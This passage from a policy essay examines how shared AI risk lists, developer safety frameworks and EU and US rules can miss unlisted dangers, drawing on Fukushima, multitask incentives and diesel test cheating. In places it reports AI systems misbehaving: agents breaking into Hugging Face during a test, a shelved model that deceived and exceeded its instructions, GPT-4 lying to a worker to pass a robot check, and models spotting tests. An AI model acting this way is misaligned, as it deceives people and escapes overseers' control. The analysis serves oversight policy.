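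Overseers can combine some of these advantages by sharing tests for the dangers they all list and still looking for others on their own, which would keep detection high for the shared dangers. They could also draw up lists separately and then all test for everything on any of them. In the model, the combined list omits a given danger with probability 0.001, and all three overseers miss a given danger with probability of about 0.009. This is better than testing only from separate lists, as long as the extra work does not lower detection below about 0.72. The gain comes from drawing up the lists separately, so it would shrink if every overseer started from last year's combined list.

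General safeguards also reduce the harm from an incomplete list of dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for terrorism, and one American expert told Acton and Hibbs that the resulting changes might have saved the reactors at Fukushima. Generators that survive an attack may also survive a flood. In AI, secure test environments and good monitoring could likewise stop harmful behavior that nobody had listed.

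### How far Fukushima is a guide to AI

The part of the case that applies most to AI oversight is that the reviews depended on one another. NISA relied on TEPCO's calculations, and the foreign experts started from NISA's account of itself. The same could happen if an AI regulator reads a developer's framework and an auditor checks whether the developer followed it. Both might do their jobs well without anyone testing the assumption the framework rests on.

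AI testers have already had an assumption fail in a similar way. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's evaluators assumed that each agent would work alone. As at TEPCO, there had been earlier signs that the assumption was wrong. But the parallel is weaker than it looks, because the failure happened inside one company, which ran the test without several outside overseers having first approved it.

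Nuclear engineers had better evidence about the missing danger than AI overseers are likely to have. Japanese researchers had found layers of sediment showing that huge tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years, and one catalog listed 12 tsunamis of more than 10 meters in and around Japan since 1498. A second opinion was useful because there was physical evidence to examine. An unlisted AI danger may have left no traces yet, so overseers with separate lists could all miss it. Independence would help more with dangers that somebody has already noticed, such as large-scale manipulation, but that others have left out because they are hard to measure.

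The danger can also change faster with AI. Fukushima Daiichi ran for 40 years, and the danger did not grow while knowledge about it slowly improved. The abilities of AI models can change within months, so a list may go out of date before its peer review is finished. But developers have revised their frameworks far more often than Japan revised its tsunami rules, so a bad assumption may not last as long.

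Fukushima is also a case people study because it went wrong. There is no matching list of accidents that common nuclear standards prevented, and a fair comparison would have to count those. The accident is good evidence that a series of reviews can miss the same danger, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

A dissenting overseer is more valuable in AI than in nuclear power because the same AI model is available in many countries. Taiwan's decision to build on higher ground protected only Taiwan, but one institute that finds an unusual danger in a model could protect users everywhere. To do so, it would need access to the model and the freedom to tell others. Britain's institute lost early access to some American models for 17 days in 2026, and its American counterpart has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing findings on frontier models. If the reports are true, other overseers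 might not learn of a danger that only the American institute had found, much as TEPCO's 15-meter estimate stayed out of public view.

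## Do developers neglect risks that the shared criteria leave out?

A risk that overseers don't check for may still do no harm if developers guard against it. Developers know their models better than outsiders do, so they are the most likely to notice a risk missing from the shared criteria. But the criteria also influence how developers spend their time. If auditors look for work on preventing biological weapons misuse but not for work on an unlisted risk, a busy manager has a reason to assign staff to biological weapons.

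### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employer who wants a worker to do several things, some much easier to measure than others. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills on the tests.

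The argument assumes that attention is limited, so that time spent on one task is taken from another. A bonus for the measured task then discourages work on the unmeasured one, because workers lose some of the bonus for each hour they spend on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract may therefore be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

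AI overseers can fine developers, delay them or make compliance easier to prove, though they do not pay them. The EU's presumption of conformity, for instance, rewards a company for meeting the standard but not for doing more.

Suppose a developer has 100 hours to divide between two equally serious risks, one covered by the shared criteria and one not. Suppose also that *h* hours of work on a risk provides √*h* units of protection, so the first few hours achieve the most. An even split gives √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 units. Spending all 100 hours on the covered risk gives √100 = 10 units, with no protection against the other.

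Most developers probably care somewhat about the uncovered risk too. A developer that cares *w* times as much about the uncovered risk as the covered one will prefer to spend 100 ÷ (1 + *w*²) hours on the covered risk.

| Concern for the uncovered risk (*w*) | Hours on covered risk | Hours on uncovered risk | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 0.25 | 94 | 6 | 12.1 |
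| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

A developer that cares half as much about the uncovered risk gets most of the possible protection. The criteria are the same in every row, so the differences in protection come from motives outside the rules, such as reputation, fear of lawsuits or staff members' consciences.

The example holds the total at 100 hours, but rules can also make companies do more safety work. A developer that would spend 20 hours on each risk without a law gets total protection of 8.9. If a law makes it spend 100 hours, all on the covered risk, total protection rises to 10, but protection against the uncovered risk falls from 4.5 to zero. Some work also helps with both risks. For example, a secure test environment can contain dangers that nobody listed.

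### Promises that became weaker

The best evidence of neglect would be staffing records showing that developers moved people away from unlisted risks after laws named other risks. Developers do not normally publish such records, so outsiders have to compare successive versions of frontier safety frameworks.

The closest thing to direct evidence concerns OpenAI. In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and said its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found hardly any commitment of this kind in the frameworks they scored, including OpenAI's 2025 version. OpenAI had weakened its promise to look for unlisted risks, though it may have kept looking.

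The law is unlikely to have caused this, because OpenAI revised the framework before California passed SB 53. Regulation seems to have led the company to restore some of what it had dropped. OpenAI's 2026 legal framework again describes structured ways of identifying risks, which the GPAI Code of Practice requires.

Two other companies weakened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In February 2025, xAI promised to let outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind first defined one threshold as accelerating AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but later referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance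 function".

Neither company clearly explained these changes. They are at most consistent with the neglect argument, because most of them affect risks on the shared list. A simpler explanation is that vague promises are harder to break, which matters more now that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The timing is only suggestive, since xAI revised its framework a month before that law passed.

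Because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal commitments in separate documents, they can treat a danger as serious even if no law mentions it. But a regulator can probably enforce the legal commitments much more easily than the others, so the companies may keep the others mainly to protect their reputations.

### Anthropic's pause and the behavior of rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 dropped that language and divided the policy into measures that Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry. It moved protection against theft of model weights by hostile states into the recommendations.

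Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

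Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was already conditional. The first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

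This is good evidence that competition can weaken safety promises, but poor evidence that developers neglect risks the criteria omit, because the old pause applied to risks that Anthropic had listed. Version 3.0 also kept the company's existing safeguards and added a category for sabotage by AI models, which simple neglect would not easily explain.

Anthropic (2026) does provide evidence that a stated threshold attracts effort, which is the first half of the multitask argument. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Thresholds may also distort how companies interpret their tests. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards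 or a pause.

Other frameworks also measure risk against rivals. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already create. Suppose the riskiest model on the market poses 10 units of risk, and every developer regards an extra 2 units as small. If five developers release models in turn, each 2 units riskier than the last, the risk doubles to 20 units without any developer breaking its commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could penalize careful companies while careless ones proceed.

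Comparisons with competitors can also raise standards. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost was similar. But the promise covers only improvements against "our prioritized risks", so it would not apply if a competitor found a good defense against a danger outside that group.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor in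 two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The best evidence that developers sometimes do more than the rules demand is OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch to keep to its own standard for how often a model may misreport its work. Deception is related to loss of control, which is on the shared list, but the American frontier laws set no limit on such misreporting.

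The company also had commercial reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and few customers want an assistant that hides what it has done. OpenAI could measure both faults, whereas the multitask model predicts that companies neglect what they cannot measure, whether or not a law mentions it. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how companies treat dangers that have no test and that customers would not notice.

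OpenAI also slowed its research that summer, pausing some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and holding back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a major one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed the slower pace on 18 August. Only days before, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. So a leading developer can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks, though an open-ended pause would be a far greater sacrifice.

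Some frameworks also cover risks that the frontier laws do not. Those of Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, cover discrimination. Naming a risk takes little effort, though, and companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to do what their frameworks say. Stelling and colleagues give this lower pressure as one possible explanation for why companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of their 65 criteria. Anthropic's policy goes a little further by requiring the company's regular risk reports to state how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can then question those decisions, even if they cannot see how much work each risk receives.

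### Diesel cars that passed the test

The car industry is a clearer example of how companies can pass a test without achieving its aim, because researchers later measured emissions outside the laboratory. Between 2000 and 2014 the EU lowered its limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, for new types of diesel car from 500 milligrams per kilometer to 80. Manufacturers showed compliance by running cars on rollers in a laboratory.

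In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published measurements of modern diesel cars on ordinary roads. On average the cars emitted about seven times the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer, or roughly 560 milligrams, which is more than the laboratory limit set in 2000. Older cars had also exceeded their limits on the road, so the rules had some effect, but much less than the official figures suggested.

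Fraud explained part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. In 2015 the American Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized an official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Other manufacturers reduced exhaust cleaning in cool weather, relying on a legal exception for protecting the engine. In 2017 the EU added road tests, which at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

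The case resembles AI models recognizing a test more than it resembles neglect of an unlisted danger. Regulators had named the right pollutant but measured it in the wrong place. If they had left it off the list, there would have been no limit to compare with the road measurements. The case shows that an entire industry can pass a test for years while falling far short of what the test was meant to ensure, and that a small group with portable instruments can expose this. AI has no equally simple instrument for measuring harm in ordinary use.

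### Paying for harm

Lawmakers can also hold companies responsible for harm itself. Under liability, a company may have to compensate people its product injures, whether or not any framework listed the danger. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a court judges afterwards whether the company took them. In the example, either rule would raise the developer's concern for the uncovered risk. Total protection gains most when the developer cares least about that risk. For instance, raising *w* from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts total protection from 10.9 to 13.4.

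Liability works best for harms with a clear cause and an identifiable victim. It does little to prevent a gradual loss of trust in elections, because nobody could prove how much of the loss each model caused. It also deters less as the possible damage grows, since a company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose only 5 percent of that amount. Even unlimited liability did not make TEPCO act on its estimate that a 15-meter tsunami could hit its Fukushima nuclear plant.

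Shared criteria can also affect how courts judge negligence. A company that followed the accepted standard will offer that as proof of reasonable care, and it is harder to argue that a danger was foreseeable if no framework mentions it. Courts do not have to accept this defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could take the same view of AI developers that all omitted the same test, if someone could show that the test was available.

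Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks. If one employee does the easily measured work and another does the rest, a bonus for the measured work no longer draws effort away from the rest. A developer could give a separate team its own budget for dangers outside the framework. With 30 of the 100 hours reserved for that team, total protection would be 13.8, even if the company's managers cared only about the covered risk. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. An auditor could check that the team exists and that nobody has reassigned its staff. Judging whether the team is looking for dangers in sensible places would be much harder, which is why companies and regulators prefer measurable tasks.

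## How do new risks get onto the shared lists?

If developers concentrate on the risks that overseers list, it matters a great deal how quickly overseers can add a new one. Laws, codes, standards and company policies each have their own process for changes. Some of these processes take years, while a developer can rewrite its own framework whenever its managers agree.

### Who can change which list

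The procedure for adding a risk to the AI Act depends on the list. Annex III groups high-risk uses under eight headings, such as employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers delegated by the European Parliament and the Council. The use must fall under one of the eight headings and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Parliament or the Council can block the addition within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can change the compute threshold for general-purpose models in the same way. To add a ninth heading or prohibit a new practice, it has to propose an amendment, which the Parliament and the Council must pass.

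*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess the high-risk uses and the prohibitions every year. The Commission must also consider new area headings by August 2028 and every four years after that, and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029.

| List | Who decides on a change | Regular review | Time a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yearly | 3 to 6 months for objections, after drafting |
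| AI Act, compute threshold | Same | No fixed date | Same |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | Parliament and Council | Yearly | Under 8 months in 2025–26 |
| AI Act, area headings | Parliament and Council | Every four years | No example yet |
| GPAI Code | Its drafters, subject to EU approval | No fixed date in the Act | About 9 months for the first version |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Yearly advice, on who is covered | No example yet |
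| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | Yearly report by a state office | A few months for the 2026 rewrite |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies, by vote | At least every five years | Up to about 3 years |
| New harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission | Not applicable | 6.1 years on average |
| Developer's framework | The developer | Yearly for large developers in California | As long as the company needs |

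By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review could therefore address an outdated compute threshold, but it doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition is part of the statute in both California and New York, so only legislators can change it.

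The GPAI Code is more open to new risks. It names four systemic risks, and signatories must use broad categories, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, to identify any others their model poses. They must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year. A developer can therefore start treating a new danger as a systemic risk before anyone amends the Code, although other signatories need not follow. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by implementing act, so revising the Code now takes one step fewer.

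ISO members vote at least every five years on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. For ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, that vote is due around the end of 2028, so a revised edition might not appear until about 2031 unless the committee starts early.

Developers have given themselves the most freedom to change their own frameworks. All twelve frameworks METR compared had a clause on updating the policy, but only nine stated conditions for halting a release. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but they do not need permission to make the change.

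### Six years for a standard, eight months for a ban

CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* breaks down the 6.1 years that a harmonised standard took on average in 2024. The Commission took 1.7 years to prepare and adopt its request, and final publication and listing took 1.2 years. Drafting took 3.1 years for European texts and 4.4 for those based on international standards, which weakens the idea that borrowing international texts saves time. CEN and CENELEC have an interest in showing that the Commission causes much of the delay, but the 1.7-year figure comes from the Commission's own evaluation.

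The AI Act's first standard, EN 18286, reached the Official Journal about three years and five months after the Commission requested it. The average time from request to Journal is about 4.4 years, so the AI committee was fairly quick despite missing its deadlines.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission would set clearer deadlines, accept interim documents as support for conformity while the full standard is unfinished, and make more use of specifications written elsewhere. Other standards organizations could help where the need is urgent or highly specialized. The Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal. The interim documents may matter more for AI than the shorter average, because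 general-purpose chatbots had existed for less than four years when the Act's first standard appeared.

Lawmakers moved much faster on a highly visible harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, also added prohibitions on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that create child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system intended to make such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Users who deliberately make such material also break the rules.

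The Commission had proposed the amending bill in November 2025. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 December. They could act this quickly partly because a bill on the AI Act was already under negotiation. A harm that came to light a year later might have had to wait for another bill.

In its first yearly review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission identified the same gap on 20 May 2026, when lawmakers were already negotiating the ban. It had collected most of its evidence a year earlier. Most member states had told it in 2025 that they saw no need to change the prohibitions because they had so little experience of applying them.

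### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, choosing instead to restrict political uses in its terms and look for influence operations after release. In July the GPAI Code named harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks. Google DeepMind added a threshold in September for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. In May 2026 OpenAI again included manipulation, this time in the framework it wrote for regulators.

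Within thirteen months, manipulation was removed from one list and added to three. The two companies had access to much the same research, including experiments in which AI-generated content was as effective as human writing. They disagreed mainly about whether tests before release can measure the danger.

The law has changed less. The AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since February 2025, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A European Commission review found that many incidents involved political disinformation, much of it deepfakes, that did not clearly match any high-risk use. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines are meant to settle whether some of these systems count as high-risk.

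### Agents that do harm during a test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in when the rules apply. Cyberattack and loss of control were already on most lists, but overseers mainly expected them from models that a company had released or was about to release.

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its test to be isolated. Other EU law, such as the law on hacking, still applies. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's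 controls might have applied here.

The requirements in OpenAI's framework also depended on a model's stage of development and level of ability. As METR quotes it, a model at the "High" level needed security controls during development and full safeguards before release. Only a model at the "Critical" level needed safeguards against the danger itself during development. A company that underestimated a model's abilities, as OpenAI did, would therefore have tested it with too little protection.

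Since July, OpenAI and the British institute have tightened their testing rules, but the lists have changed less. EU lawmakers adopted their amendment eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and left the exemption for testing in place. The yearly reviews cover only the high-risk uses and the prohibitions, so they will not address the exemption. The Commission may propose a change at any time, but the first scheduled review that would clearly include the exemption is the full evaluation due in August 2029.

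### Finding a risk that nobody has listed

All these procedures depend on somebody noticing the danger. One way to find dangers is open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model and choose their own targets. For a study published in 2022, Anthropic paid workers to make nearly 39,000 attempts to draw harmful output from its models. The results ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Testers can also find one danger while looking for another. Before the release of GPT-4, evaluators checking whether it could replicate itself saw it tell a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a test meant to keep out robots.

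These discoveries depend on giving the model or the testers some freedom, which has drawbacks. AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 adversely affected a real software developer. Red teaming is also poor at finding harms that build up slowly, since a tester usually sees only one conversation or task.

Incident reports work better for identifying harms that are already widespread. For its review, the European Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a monitor run by the OECD. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or covered by other laws. About 30 percent (roughly 1,100) deserved closer study, and officials used these to identify the gap on intimate deepfakes. But the monitor relies mostly on news coverage, so it would miss anything a company kept to itself, such as the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026. The officials also set aside incidents that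 presented only hypothetical risks, which was sensible for a review that needed proof of harm but meant the method could not have identified a danger in advance.

Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of trouble, is meant to get new risks onto the shared lists. The Commission's consultation in the summer of 2025 partly served this purpose. It drew 547 responses, and about a fifth of respondents proposed additions to the high-risk list. Several of them, and one member state, raised chatbots that act as companions or offer mental health support. The Commission agreed that these needed close monitoring but did not change the list. A use must pose a "demonstrable and comparable risk" to be added, and an early warning usually cannot establish that.

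Another member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. Officials thought existing cybersecurity law covered the danger. Even if they had agreed to the ban, it would probably not have applied to OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI intended them to attack only its own test software.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, gathers what researchers already know. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were increasingly able to recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The warning was good, but it did not cover harm caused by a test itself, such as the harm at Hugging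 Face five months later.

The International AI Safety Report covers a wider range of risks than most developers' frameworks because it includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. But the 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to other efforts, such as a United Nations panel. The report's reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which can correct technical mistakes but already work from similar lists of risks. The report makes no policy recommendations, and no regulator has to respond to it.

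### The cost of changing too fast

Faster revision also has risks. During negotiations on the 2026 amendment, Finland objected to complicating the bill with new prohibitions. In comments published by the Council of the EU, it argued that they would reduce predictability and that companies and public bodies needed notice well before August. Ireland supported the ban on abusive images. Events justified the ban because the harm was serious and the safeguards were known, but Finland's argument would be stronger for a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

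If overseers revised a list every year and each new entry needed a harmonised standard, the list would change three more times before the first standard arrived, even if that standard kept to the four-year schedule. Many companies would wait to see which entries lasted. Frequent changes to tests also make it harder to tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's.

A quick procedure also makes it easy to drop a risk, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Removal is harder under the AI Act, where the Commission must show that a use no longer poses a high risk and that taking it off the high-risk list would not reduce people's overall protection. Developers could adopt a similar rule for their own frameworks, adding a risk on modest evidence but publishing a full case before removing one.

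Overseers could also update reporting requirements more often than product requirements. For example, a regulator could ask developers each year what they know about companion chatbots. Answering would take some staff time and might produce the evidence that the Commission lacked. The regulator could easily drop a mistaken question the following year, but a company that has redesigned its product to meet a mistaken requirement cannot easily recover the money it spent.
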